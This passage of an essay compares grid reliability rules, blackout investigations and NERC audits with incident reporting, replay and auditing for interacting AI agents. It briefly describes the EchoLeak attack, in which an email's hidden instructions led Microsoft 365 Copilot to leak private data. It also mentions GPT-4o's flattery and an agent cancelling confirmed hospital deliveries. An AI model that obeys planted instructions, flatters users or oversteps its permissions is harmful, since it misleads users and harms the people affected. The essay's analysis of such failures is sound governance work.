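NERC (2025) offers more direct evidence of compliance. According to plant owners' data, 99% of winter generating capacity can operate at each plant's "extreme cold weather temperature". The standard defines this as the temperature below which the local temperature has fallen in only 0.2% of winter hours since 2000, or about four hours in an average winter. But owners' statements have been unreliable in the past. The official inquiries into Uri and Elliott found that about four-fifths of freezing failures happened at temperatures that, according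 to the owners' records, the plants should have been able to withstand.

#### Winter Storm Fern

Winter Storm Fern, in late January 2026, was the most recent severe test. In *Testimony of James B. Robb* (2026), NERC's chief executive told Congress that operators had not needed to cut anyone off. About a million people did lose power, but because ice brought down trees and local lines. In Texas, the grid operator did not even have to ask customers to save electricity, according to ERCOT's *Winter Storm Fern* (2026).

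Robb credited years of winter preparation but still called the storm a "near-miss". Operators declared 26 energy emergency alerts between 24 January and 3 February, two of them at the highest level, and the Department of Energy issued 20 emergency orders. The storm was also less cold than forecast, and school and business closures reduced demand. A September review by FERC and NERC found that the storms of early 2026 knocked out about as much generation as those of January 2025, and less than earlier storms. So the revised standard has not yet brought a visible gain of its own. FERC attributes the longer-term improvement partly to the cold-weather standards, but also to lessons from earlier storms, better awareness of conditions and generators that committed to run ahead of the cold.

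Other explanations have little to do with NERC's rules. Howland (2026), in *Unplanned power plant outages fell sharply during 2025/26 winter storms*, reports that power transfers between regions were also important. *Winter Storm Fern Shows the Value of Transmission and Diverse Generation*, a consultancy's analysis, makes a similar case and adds that fossil-fuel plants accounted for most of the generator outages. Goggin (2026) reports that at peak demand in the Southwest Power Pool, which covers much of the Great Plains, 25% of gas capacity was out of service, compared with 1% of wind capacity.

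Grid reliability also depends on gas supply, and Robb said the gas system performed significantly better during Fern than in earlier major winter storms. NERC's standards bind power plants but not gas wells or pipelines, so they can't explain much of that improvement.

Plants became less reliable over 2025 as a whole but more reliable in its hardest winter week, which is some evidence in favour of the cold-weather rules. If newer or better-run plants had caused the winter gain, reliability should have improved during the rest of the year too. This suggests that winter preparation worked, but it doesn't show how much of it companies would have done without a legal duty.

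### Preventing cascades and preventing shortages

In February 2021 the Texas grid ran short of power but did not collapse. Its frequency stayed below 59.4 Hz for more than four minutes. If it had stayed there for nine, many more generators would have disconnected automatically. Operators stopped the frequency from falling further by cutting off power to some customers. NERC's standards already required them to have plans for doing so.

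The response prevented a cascade, but hundreds of people still died. Controlled cuts are supposed to rotate so that no one goes without power for long, but the shortage was so large that many homes had no power for days. A standard that limits how far a failure spreads may not reduce the original shortage.

The record on cascades is short but moderately favourable. The standards target faults that investigators found in 2003, such as overgrown trees and unsuitable relay settings, and there are clear engineering reasons why fixing these should reduce cascades. One regional cascade has happened under the mandatory standards, in 2011. Robb reported no cascading failures or uncontrolled separations during Fern, even though the system was under heavy strain. But new kinds of equipment can bring back the risk of cascades. In February 2025, data centres in the eastern grid dropped 1.8 GW of demand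 after a single transmission fault, and no NERC standard covered how they should respond.

The standards have probably helped existing plants run in the cold, but they can't make anyone build new ones. Robb told Congress that 13 of the 23 areas NERC assesses face difficulty securing enough supply over the next decade, because demand is growing faster than generation. Even plants that are fully protected against freezing also need fuel to run. POWER Magazine reports that for several days in late January 2026, all gas-fired generation in New England relied on deliveries from stores of liquefied natural gas.

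NERC expects the same weakness this winter. Most generators have prepared for extreme cold (Walton, 2026, *Most generators prepared for extreme cold, but risks remain*). But parts of the Midwest, the Southeast and New England could still run short in severe weather because of limits on pipelines and power lines (Walton, 2026, *Fuel constraints could challenge grid this winter, despite resource improvements*).

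## How are blackouts investigated, and could agent failures be?

A large blackout can involve thousands of events within a few minutes, on equipment that belongs to many companies. Investigators have to put the events in order and then work out which ones caused the others. A failure that spread across several companies' AI agents would pose much the same problem, but few rules yet require those companies to keep the records investigators would need.

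### From first report to recommendations

In North America, an investigation usually starts with a report that a company must file. The NERC standard EOP-004 normally gives companies 24 hours to report events above set thresholds, such as a large loss of generation. Another standard, PRC-002, requires important substations and power plants to have recorders that log each time a switch opens or closes and capture the current and voltage during a fault. The recorders' clocks must be within 2 milliseconds of universal time, and the recordings must stay retrievable for ten days. The 2003 blackout task force recommended synchronized recorders after its investigators struggled to establish the order of events.

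Investigators also need the power to demand data. FERC's regulations require every user, owner and operator of the bulk power system to give NERC the information it needs, so a company can't withhold a recording to avoid embarrassment.

Once investigators have the recordings, they combine them into a single timeline. The timeline shows the order of events but not which events caused the others. To test causes, investigators build a computer model of the grid, check that it reproduces the recorded voltages and frequencies, and then change one thing at a time. If the simulated grid doesn't black out when a certain line stays in service, the loss of that line contributed to the blackout.

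The investigators then make recommendations, and somebody should check whether companies carry them out. That check is easy to neglect. For example, the advice on protecting power plants from freezing went unheeded.

### Candour and punishment

NERC learns from disturbances through a voluntary event analysis programme, which is separate from enforcement. The company that had the problem usually writes the first account, and NERC publishes "lessons learned" without naming it. An enforcement inquiry decides whether a company broke a standard and can end in a fine. After the September 2011 blackout in the Southwest, FERC and NERC staff published their findings on the causes in April 2012. The penalties came in 2014 and 2015, after separate investigations.

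The two aims conflict. Suppose an engineer knows that a relay tripped because she entered the wrong setting. Investigators need her to tell them, and other companies may have made the same mistake. But if her statement could become evidence against her employer, the company's lawyers will want to see it first and may advise her to volunteer nothing. Yet a company that never faces punishment has little reason to pay for recorders that might show it was at fault.

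Using separate teams only partly solves this, because enforcement staff can read a published report and use it to decide where to look. US aviation law goes further by barring lawyers from using the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about an accident as evidence in a suit for damages. Another option is to punish missing records more heavily than embarrassing ones, so a company is better off having the evidence. Such a rule could have helped investigators of the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal.

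### The Iberian panel and its missing data

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, continental Spain and Portugal lost all power. EU law requires an expert panel to investigate any incident that serious, and ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's high-voltage network operators, set one up two weeks later. The panel published a factual account in October 2025 and a 472-page final report on 20 March 2026.

The panel's 49 members came from network operators, regional coordination centres, national regulators and the EU's agency for energy regulators. Its leaders, Klaus Kaschnitz from Austria and Richárd Balog from Hungary, worked for operators that the blackout had not affected. But the membership list in ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* includes an expert from Red Eléctrica, which runs Spain's high-voltage grid, and three from the Spanish regulator. These four knew the Spanish system well, but they worked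 for organizations whose decisions the panel had to examine.

The panel had a legal mandate but still struggled to get data. By late May, Red Eléctrica had told it that Spanish power plants and local distribution companies were reluctant to share their records, citing confidentiality. ENTSO-E asked the responsible Spanish minister for help in a letter, *Data Collection for the investigation of the 28 April 2025 Iberian Blackout* (2025), and promised to use the data only to investigate the incident. Portugal and France delivered their data on time, according to ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* (2026).

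The panel never received some of the Spanish data, and WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) reproduces two passages from the final report that explain the consequences. The panel could not find out why some generators had tripped before the collapse, because their owners said they had no fault recordings. It also had trouble establishing the exact order of events that happened close together, because some clocks were not synchronized accurately enough. For small solar systems, the panel relied partly on aggregate data that two inverter makers volunteered, according to pv magazine.

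Outsiders can't tell whether the missing recordings never existed or some owners preferred not to look for them. An owner whose plant had tripped too early risked trouble by producing a recording, and the panel couldn't penalize an owner who had none.

### How high voltage spread

Low voltage made the 2003 cascade in Ohio worse, but in Spain the voltage was too high. A high-voltage line that carries little current produces reactive power, which raises the voltage, and generators can lower the voltage by absorbing that power. Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed it in a fixed proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage. A plant that absorbed 20 units while producing 100 MW would absorb only 10 units at 50 MW. A drop in output therefore raised the voltage in two ways, because the plant absorbed less reactive power and the lines, carrying less current, produced more.

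*The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026) describes how the trouble began half an hour before the collapse, when power and voltage started to oscillate. A single renewable plant's control system caused the first episode, at 12:03. In the second, at 12:19, generators in Iberia swung against those in eastern Europe, a pattern that operators knew well. The operators reconnected ten lines, reduced exports to France and disconnected some reactors, which are coils that absorb reactive power. These steps calmed the oscillations but also raised the voltage.

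At 12:32 the voltage was still within its limits, but it started to climb again. The times and amounts below come from Bialek and from ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), the panel's briefing on its findings.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:57 | Large renewable plants in Spain reduce output by about 500 MW. Smaller wind and solar units totalling 208 MW disconnect for unknown reasons. |
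| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips on high voltage and disconnects 355 MW of generation. |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz. |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 MW disconnects across five provinces. |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe, and automatic load shedding begins. |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect. |
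| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnects, and the blackout is complete. |

Each plant that disconnected had been absorbing reactive power, so its loss pushed the voltage up and tripped more plants. Load shedding, which engineers had designed for a shortage of generation, then raised the voltage further because the customers it cut off had also been absorbing reactive power.

Kaschnitz put the point of no return in Spain at 12:33:18, 78 seconds after the final rise began. Only automatic equipment could have responded in that time, whereas the coordinators in 2003 had an hour.

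### No single cause

The panel's simulations helped rule out some popular explanations. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, the simulations showed that Spain and Portugal would have fallen out of step even with more inertia, the steadying effect of heavy spinning generators. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) notes that many commentators blamed a lack of inertia. Larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. Bialek adds that blocking the load shedding would not have prevented the blackout.

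The panel concluded that several weaknesses had combined:

- Renewable plants did not adjust their reactive power when the voltage changed.
- Some conventional generators fell short of a requirement to match their reactive-power targets at least 75% of the time, and this cost them nothing.
- Operators switched reactors by hand. About 58% of the reactor capacity was connected at 12:32, and they had no time to connect the rest.
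- Spain allowed its 400 kV network to reach 435 kV, compared with 420 kV in Portugal, which left little or no margin before plants could disconnect.
- Many plants had protection settings that broke the requirements or did not suit the grid's needs, so some disconnected too early.

Some of these weaknesses were violations, but others came from the rules themselves. Spanish regulation required the renewable plants to use a fixed proportion. Investigators looking only for violations would have missed this, just as the 2003 list of violations left out the trees.

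#### The argument over blame

The dispute over blame began long before the panel finished. The Spanish government and the grid operator, Red Eléctrica, published separate reports in the same week of June 2025 (ENTSO-E, *Expert Panel will review the reports on the 28th April blackout*, 2025). The government put much of the blame on Red Eléctrica for getting the mix of power plants wrong (Industrial News, *Iberia blackout caused by ‘overvoltage’ and ‘chain reaction’ says Spain*). Red Eléctrica (2025) replied that it had planned the day assuming all generators would meet their obligations. The generating companies Iberdrola and Endesa sponsored a technical review by EPRI, a US research institute, which pointed to persistent problems with high voltage on the Spanish grid.

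The panel stated that its final report did not assign liability, so the report can't clear anyone. The panel's list of causes also includes the reactors that the grid operator, Red Eléctrica, switched by hand. Red Eléctrica (2026) therefore read too much into the report when it announced, on the day the report came out, that it had not failed and that the report showed no conduct on its part that could have caused the blackout.

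In April 2026, Spain's regulator, which had three people on the panel, opened enforcement cases against Red Eléctrica and the big generating companies. Bialek, writing in August, did not yet know the results. There is no sign that the three misused any information, but a generator deciding how much to tell the panel had reason to consider that the regulator's staff would read it.

#### Recommendations that nobody has to follow

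The panel made 22 recommendations. Several address the causes directly, such as switching reactors automatically and having renewable plants respond to voltage. Others would make the next investigation easier. The panel wanted a permanent framework for sharing data, so that investigators would not have to negotiate with each company's lawyers after a blackout. It wanted companies to be able to deliver forensic data within 24 hours. It also wanted operators to examine every unexpected generator trip in normal operation, since this can reveal a wrong setting before it contributes to a blackout.

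The recommendations are voluntary, and the panel wrote that responsibility for carrying them out and monitoring progress "rests exclusively with each recipient" (The Portugal News, 2026). According to ACER, the agency for energy regulators, an earlier panel on Iberia's separation from the European grid in July 2021 had called on network operators and regulators to follow up its advice. Spain acted on one central problem before the final report. Bialek reports that in October 2025 Red Eléctrica started authorizing renewable plants to control voltage.

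### What the law requires after an AI incident

The main AI incident laws require companies to notify a public authority of serious incidents, but they are much less specific than the grid's rules about the evidence an investigator would need.

| Law | Who has to report | What they report | Deadline | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental-rights law | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | In practice, probably December 2027 |
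| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that causes death or injury | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Safety incidents of a similar kind | 72 hours | January 2027, as enacted |

Article 73 was due to apply from August 2026, but a July 2026 amendment postponed the Act's duties to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). Because Article 73 only concerns high-risk systems, it will probably have little practical effect before those dates, whatever its formal start date. Since August 2025, the Act has also required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents.

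None of these laws would clearly cover the battery shortage. The American laws apply to developers of large models and focus on extreme harm, so the retailer, the supplier and the haulier would have nothing to report. The EU's list of high-risk uses does not include ordering, pricing or freight booking. Even if the cancelled delivery contributed to a patient's death, Article 73 would apply only if one of the agents counted as a high-risk system.

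#### One system at fault

*EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) makes a related criticism of the European Commission's draft guidelines on Article 73. It objects that the draft assumes a single system and a single occurrence behind each incident, and argues that the guidelines should recognize that harm can come from interactions between systems and can build up over many small events.

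The wording of the Act supports their concern. A provider's deadline runs from when it establishes a link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between its own system and the harm. The Act counts indirect causes, so a cascade isn't excluded in principle. But in the battery story, no company's own records would give it grounds to suspect a link to a hospital's shortage. Better guidelines would not fix this unless somebody could combine the companies' records.

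Some of Fernández Ashman and colleagues' examples support their case better than others. In Germany's fuel market, pricing algorithms reacted to each other and prices rose without any explicit coordination. The interaction caused real harm, but higher fuel prices are probably not a "serious incident" under the Act, however many systems are involved. Their complaint that the draft offers outsiders no structured way to report seems more important for cascades. In the battery story, only the hospital group knows that something has gone wrong, and it doesn't run any of the agents.

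### What investigators need to know

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, offer the most detailed account of the evidence an investigator would need. They divide causes into three kinds:

- System factors come from how developers built the agent, including its training, its standing instructions and the software around the model.
- Contextual factors come from the situation, such as an ambiguous task, a broken tool or a web page with hidden instructions.
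- Cognitive errors are visible mistakes in what the agent did with its inputs. It may overlook something, misunderstand it, choose badly or carry out a good choice incorrectly.

One incident can involve all three. EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025, let an attacker extract private data by sending an email with hidden instructions. The user didn't have to do anything. Ezell and colleagues concluded from public information that Copilot's filters had failed to catch the email, but they couldn't tell whether the model mistook the hidden instructions for the user's own or identified them as malicious and complied anyway. To find out, investigators would need the model's inputs and written reasoning, and records of Microsoft's defences and how it changed them.

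Ezell and colleagues suggest that companies put the less sensitive facts in every incident report, including the exact model version and the tools the agent could use. Companies would keep fuller records, such as complete logs and the state of each tool, and give them to investigators on request. A model's written reasoning can mislead investigators, because it doesn't always match the process that produced the answer.

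Companies often delete the logs too soon for this to work. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI let approved customers opt for no storage. Ten days of data can be enough for grid recorders because a blackout is obvious immediately, but a hospital group might take two months to trace a shortage to a pattern of cancelled deliveries.

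Even the developer may not know the cause of a failure. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The company suspected that the problem came from a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial alone. The blackout in Spain was similar, because standard measures against oscillations helped create the conditions for it.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes incident analysis in AI safety as "nascent" and distinguishes analyzing the causes of one incident from searching for patterns across many. Some researchers have used language models to infer likely causes from incident reports, but if a report lacks the logs, the causes inferred from it are only hypotheses to test.

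### One failure, three companies

The framework of Ezell and colleagues mainly concerns an incident with one agent. For the battery shortage, at least three companies would have to hold matching records:

| Record | Retailer | Supplier | Haulier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages and data | The sales figures the ordering agent read, and the order it sent | The order as it arrived, the demand estimate, and every price the agent published | All bids for truck space, and the cancellation it sent to the hospital group |
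| Model version and settings | The exact model, its instructions and the date of the last change | The same, with the rule that links price to demand | The same, with the rule for ranking bids |
| Permissions | The largest order the agent could place without approval | How far the agent could move a price without approval | Whether the agent could cancel a confirmed delivery, and who allowed this |
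| Clock time | When the agent read the data and sent the order | When the order arrived and when each price changed | When each bid arrived and when the agent cancelled the delivery |

The messages show how the fault spread, and the permissions show where a limit could have stopped it. If the haulier's agent had no authority to cancel confirmed deliveries, it failed differently from an agent that acted within its authority.

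Clock errors can make an effect appear to come before its cause. Suppose the retailer sends its order at 02:00:10 and the supplier's agent raises the price at 02:00:40. If the retailer's clock is a minute fast, its log will show the order at 02:01:10. An investigator comparing the two logs would think the price rose first and the retailer bought in response.

A shared order number would reveal the mistake, since the supplier can't receive an order before the retailer sends it. But order numbers wouldn't help with the four other retailers, whose agents reacted to a published price and may never have exchanged a message with the first retailer. Investigators would need to know when each agent read the price. For agents that take seconds over each step, ordinary internet time services are accurate enough, and investigators don't need the millisecond accuracy of a grid recorder.

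Getting the companies to hand over the records would be harder. The records reveal prices, customers and negotiating rules, and competition law limits what rival retailers may show one another, so a neutral investigator would have to collect them. Even the Iberian panel, a neutral investigator with a legal mandate and a promise of confidentiality, didn't get everything it asked for. The companies would probably also need help from the developers of their models, since a company that rents a model can't give an investigator access to the model's internals.

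### What can a replay prove?

Grid investigators can test a suspected cause by simulation because the physics stays the same. This is getting harder even on the grid. Bialek argues that the behaviour of power systems depends increasingly on the software in inverters, and that engineers don't yet fully understand how thousands of inverters behave together.

Investigators would replay an agent's decision by giving the same model the same inputs and checking whether it acts the same way. Ezell and colleagues list the requirements, including the exact model version, the temperature (a setting that controls how much the output varies) and the random seed. The investigators would also have to give the agent the stock levels and prices it saw at the time, because the live ones will have changed.

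Replaying an agent's run may still give a different result each time. Developers usually process many users' requests together, and tiny rounding differences that depend on the batch can change a word, and the rest of the answer may then diverge. Because a single replay proves very little, investigators can use many replays to estimate how likely the agent was to act as it did.

Suppose investigators replay the retailer's decision 100 times with the original data, and the agent places the double order in 62 runs. They then remove the duplicated week of sales, change nothing else, and get a double order in only 3 of 100 runs. At most about 3 of the 62 double orders would have happened without the fault, so there is at least a 95% chance (59 out of 62) that the fault caused the real double order. This estimate ignores sampling error and assumes the replay matches the original conditions.

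Failing to reproduce an action is weaker evidence than reproducing it. An agent that places a double order 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of never doing so in 100 runs (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). If it handles a thousand orders a night, it would place about 30 double orders a night. A company could not clear its agent by showing that it behaved well in 100 replays.

Replaying the whole chain can also mislead. If the retailer's agent repeats its mistake in 60% of runs, the supplier's agent responds as before in 50% of those, and the haulier's agent does so in 40% of the remainder, the full sequence will appear in only 12% of runs. Investigators would learn more by testing each agent separately with the inputs in its log. They could then try a remedy at each step, such as an order limit, much as the Iberian panel tested larger reserves of reactive power.

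Investigators can't do any of this if the model no longer exists. Pan and colleagues warn that evidence about one configuration may stop being valid when a prompt, model or tool changes, so a replay on the next version may reveal little about the original failure. Article 73 partly addresses this problem by requiring a provider to inform the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. But the provider has to know there has been an incident, and in the battery story all three companies could have replaced their models before the hospital group complained.

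## How is compliance audited?

NERC's Compliance Monitoring and Enforcement Program (CMEP) is meant to find the sorts of weakness that cause blackouts before the power goes out. Companies find most violations themselves and report them, while the program's auditors find only a minority.

### From registration to penalty

NERC's registry first determines which standards a company has to follow. In an inherent risk assessment, the regional body then estimates how much harm the company could do to the grid, given what it owns and operates. A utility that runs the high-voltage lines around a large city ranks far above the owner of one small wind farm. The regional body then decides which standards to check at that company and how. NERC and the regional bodies also agree each year on priority risks, based partly on recent grid events, and publish them in a plan such as Texas RE's *2026 CMEP IP*.

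The regional bodies have three main ways of checking:

- In a scheduled audit, a team examines the company's compliance with a set of standards. The companies that operate the high-voltage network have traditionally had one at least every three years.
- A spot check covers less, often a single standard, and can happen between audits.
- In a self-certification, the company checks itself and formally states whether it complied. WECC's *Oversight Trends Update* (2026) lists extreme-weather preparation and physical security among the subjects that western companies had to certify for 2025.

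A company gets about nine months' notice of an audit. The auditors don't have time to look at everything, so they ask for a complete list of, say, the company's protective relays, pick a sample and request evidence for each relay in it. ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP May 2026 Update Letter* (2026) tells companies in its region, which includes Ohio, to prepare with the latest templates for these requests.

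Suppose a crew on the four-line network replaces a worn switch with one that can carry only 90 MW, and nobody changes the line's official rating of 100 MW. The operators still think 75 MW per line is secure, but if another line fails, this one will have to carry 100 MW and will overload. Mistakes in ratings are common. The standard on ratings, FAC-008, has been among the three most-reported operations and planning standards for five years, according to NERC's *Compliance Monitoring and Enforcement Program and Organization Registration and Certification Program Mid-Year Report* (2025).

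If an engineer notices the wrong rating, the company files a self-report that explains what happened and how long it lasted. It also has to mitigate the violation, which means correcting the rating, looking for the same mistake on other lines and changing the procedure that allowed it. Companies that have shown they manage compliance well can "self-log" minimal-risk violations without filing a separate report for each one. Of the mitigation completed over the past five years, companies finished about 80% within six months of the report.

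The regional body then rates the risk and chooses one of four treatments:

| Treatment | Typical use | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance exception | Minimal risk | The company fixes the problem and pays nothing. |
| Find, Fix, Track and Report | Some minimal and moderate risks | The same, with a brief public entry in a spreadsheet |
| Spreadsheet notice of penalty | Moderate risk | A short record, sometimes with a fine |
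| Full notice of penalty | The most serious cases | A detailed record, usually with a fine |

A penalty takes effect 30 days after NERC files it with FERC, unless the company or FERC asks for a review. Companies nearly always settle. First and Faugust write that contested cases "can be counted on two hands", and that FERC has reviewed the full evidence afresh only once, in 2015, when it upheld a $52,000 penalty.

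In the first half of 2025, the regional bodies received 863 reports of possible violations. Companies found nearly 80% of these through their own controls, and audits and other outside checks found the rest. Fewer than 10% of the violations that enforcers finished processing in those months posed a moderate or serious risk.

The 80% figure probably understates what audits achieve. A company with nine months' notice of an audit has good reason to search its own records first, and anything it finds counts as its own discovery.

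### Paperwork for every violation

At first, NERC and its regional bodies audited companies against all the standards that applied to them, whatever their size or potential to harm the grid. FERC also required prompt reports of every violation. Some commenters had asked it to require reports only of violations that materially affected reliability, but FERC refused because it thought labelling some violations "less significant" would be subjective and send the wrong signal.

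Even a trivial violation with no fine came with a file containing a settlement agreement, a second document that restated the settlement, the original self-report or audit report, a mitigation plan, and proof that the company had carried out the plan. The enforcers received more than 1,200 reports of violations in 2008 alone and soon had a large backlog.

In October 2009 NERC asked FERC to clear 564 penalties against 140 companies in a single filing. Of these, 541 were for zero dollars. The other 23 ranged from $1,000 to $15,000 and totaled $91,000. FERC accepted the filing and said that the length of the record for a violation should match the violation's importance. It later suggested treating minor cases more like parking or speeding tickets.

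NERC tried several shorter formats before one lasted. In September 2011 it introduced "Find, Fix, Track and Report" with a batch of 117 possible violations. If a company had already fixed a minimal-risk problem, NERC recorded it as a brief entry in a spreadsheet. FERC approved the method in 2012, on condition that somebody verified the fixes and the public could see the entries. In 2013 it let NERC extend the method to some moderate-risk problems, but refused to drop the requirement for a senior officer to attest that the company had fixed the problem.

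A year later FERC concluded that the programme had made enforcement more efficient, but that it was "difficult to gauge the direct benefit" to reliability. Enforcement sped up only slightly at first, with the average age of a violation falling from 11.86 months in 2012 to 11.2 months in 2013.

In 2014, NERC began fitting each audit to the company's risks, and it added self-logging and compliance exceptions. It wanted to keep the exceptions confidential, arguing that publishing trivial lapses helped nobody. FERC rejected that proposal in 2015 because outsiders would have been unable to judge whether the regional entities were treating companies alike.

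NERC's violation backlog fell by nearly 50% in 2025, according to RTO Insider's *NERC Says Violation Backlog Dropped in 2025* (2026). Companies now learn the outcome of their cases sooner, and staff have more time for serious ones. But closing cases faster doesn't show that the grid is more reliable, so FERC's 2014 remark still applies.

### A $10 million penalty

In January 2019 NERC filed a $10 million penalty for 127 violations of its cybersecurity standards, known as the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards. It was NERC's largest cybersecurity penalty up to then. NERC withheld the company's name, but press reports identified it as Duke Energy, one of the largest US utilities.

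The standards cover matters such as who can enter secure rooms and log in to critical computers, how quickly a company installs security updates, and whether it tracks changes to its systems. The company reported some of the violations itself, and auditors found others. NERC rated 52 as minimal risk, 62 as moderate and 13 as serious. It judged that together they posed a serious risk, because many had lasted a long time and the company had repeatedly failed to apply basic protections.

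NERC's notice of penalty attributed much of the trouble to too little management involvement in the compliance programme and poor communication within the company. The company agreed to create a central department to oversee cybersecurity compliance, involve senior leaders more closely, buy company-wide tools for managing equipment and access, and run yearly compliance drills.

The fine works out at about $79,000 per violation. The case was serious because of the pattern, which the enforcers could easily have missed if they had closed each violation separately. Any fast track for minor violations carries this risk, because forty small lapses with the same cause can pass through one by one unless somebody checks a company's new violations against its old ones. The regional bodies do look for repeats, and NERC reports that fewer than 16% of moderate and serious violations over the past five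 years involved an aggravating history.

Because details of a security weakness can help attackers, the staffs of FERC and NERC decided in 2020 to stop publishing cybersecurity violations altogether. Other utilities therefore can't read the case files and have to rely on anonymous summaries, such as the one FERC (2024) issued after its own audits.

Most fines are far smaller. RTO Insider's *AEP, Springdale to Pay $180K in NERC Penalties* (2026) covers two utilities that broke standards on protective relay settings, and RTO Insider reported a separate case in which Georgia Power agreed to pay $175,000. Relay violations are more than paperwork errors, given the part relays played in the 2003 blackout. Fines of this size won't trouble a large utility much, though, and the mitigation work and bad publicity may well matter more.

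### What audits miss

The most obvious gap is paper compliance, where the documents are in order but the equipment doesn't match them. An auditor who reads the rating sheet for the line with the new switch will see a complete, signed record of 100 MW, so somebody has to inspect the switch itself to find the mismatch. Power plants' cold-weather records were unreliable in the same way.

Auditors can also miss violations because they check only a sample. If 10 of a company's 500 relays have wrong settings and the auditors pick 20 at random, there is about a two-thirds chance that all 20 will be set correctly. The audit would probably catch a company with a hundred wrong settings, but a single relay with wrong settings can be enough to spread a cascade.

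FERC runs its own cybersecurity audits. Besides reviewing documents, its staff interview people at several levels, visit sites and watch computer systems in operation, according to *FERC's 2025 Lessons Learned*, a summary by the security vendor Industrial Defender. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Staff Audit Report Identifies CIP Standard Compliance Risks in FY2025* (2025) reports that most of the audited companies' procedures met the requirements, but some potential violations and security risks remained.

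One lesson concerned how companies rate the importance of their computer systems, which determines the protections the standards require. Beard (2025) reports in *FERC emphasizes cyber impact rating compliance in findings from annual bulk power* that FERC's staff warned that a company that rates a system wrongly may not apply the controls the risk calls for. An auditor who accepts a wrong rating and checks only the controls it requires will find nothing wrong. A company can make this mistake by leaving small solar and battery units out of a control centre's rating, even though the centre may control a great many of them.

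Audits also check only for compliance with existing rules. Before the cold-weather standards, a plant with no protection against freezing could pass every audit. FERC's auditors partly address this gap by listing useful security practices that no standard requires, but companies are free to ignore them.

#### Reasons to hide, and reasons to report too much

A system that depends on self-reports has to make reporting a violation cheaper than hiding it. Suppose a violation would cost a company $100,000 if auditors found it and $20,000 if the company reported it first. If the auditors have a 30% chance of finding it, hiding it costs $30,000 on average, so the company should report it. If they have only a 10% chance, hiding it costs $10,000 on average, which is cheaper than reporting. Audits therefore matter even when they find few violations, because the risk of being caught gives companies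 a reason to report.

NERC usually does not fine companies for minor violations, which removes most of the temptation to hide them. Companies may still be tempted to hide serious violations, because the fine may be large even if they report themselves.

A company can also avoid finding violations by not looking for them. WECC recently found a company with outdated or missing documents, incomplete processes and little understanding of its obligations. A company like that would probably report few violations because it would not recognize them. For this reason, NERC treats a large number of self-reports as a sign that companies detect problems well.

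That creates the opposite temptation, to report every trivial lapse to look diligent. The totals also depend on how often people have a chance to break each standard. Five cybersecurity standards accounted for more than 800 violations in 2025, compared with 89 for the standard on maintaining protective relays. Staff grant and remove computer access all the time but test a relay only every few years, so the counts are weak evidence of which rules matter more to the grid.

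NERC recently added an "abeyance period" to some new standards to ease companies' fear of penalties while they learn a new rule. It was meant to keep that fear from delaying standards, but it could also lead companies to report more honestly on whether a rule works. Rules for AI agents would probably need a similar period, since nobody would know at first which rules were practical.

### What an auditor can inspect at an AI company

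No comparable programme exists for AI agents. The most developed proposal for AI audits, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Miles Brundage and colleagues, January 2026), covers the companies that build the most capable models. Outside experts with secure access to confidential information would verify these companies' claims about safety and security, and compare their practices with relevant standards.

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, according to how much confidence an audit can justify. AAL-1 is a time-limited audit of particular systems, similar to the better outside testing that developers already arrange. At AAL-4, verification would be continuous and would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditors, so governments could rely on it in a treaty. They recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the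 most advanced ones.

The levels measure how strong the evidence is, not how safe the company is. An AAL-4 audit could show very reliably that a developer's safeguards are poor. NERC's self-certifications would rank near the bottom of such a scale and FERC's site visits rather higher, although both might assess compliance with the same standard.

Confidence in an audit depends heavily on what the auditors can access. *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes three kinds of access. With black-box access, auditors can only send a model inputs and read its outputs. White-box access lets them examine and modify the model's internals, which can reveal failures that ordinary inputs would not trigger. "Outside-the-box" access covers the material around the model, such as documentation, training data and the developer's own test results.

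The battery retailer rents its model, so it can't give an auditor white-box access. But it can show the auditor the agent's instructions, tools, spending limit and records, which may matter more than the model's internals for assessing the risk of cascades. For example, a $5,000 order limit enforced by ordinary software blocks a $50,000 order regardless of the model's reasoning.

Companies can already get certificates for how they manage AI under an international standard called ISO/IEC 42001. Auditors mainly check that a company has procedures for assessing risks and assigning responsibility, and that it follows them. These checks are useful, but a company could pass them and still run an agent that mistakenly cancels hospital deliveries.

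### Auditing agents that deal with other companies

An audit of connected agents would need to test at least four things that a review of documents would miss:

| Subject | What the company can show | What the auditor could do |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | A list of agents, with the tools and limits of each | Tell a copy of the haulier's agent to cancel a confirmed delivery, and see whether the software blocks it |
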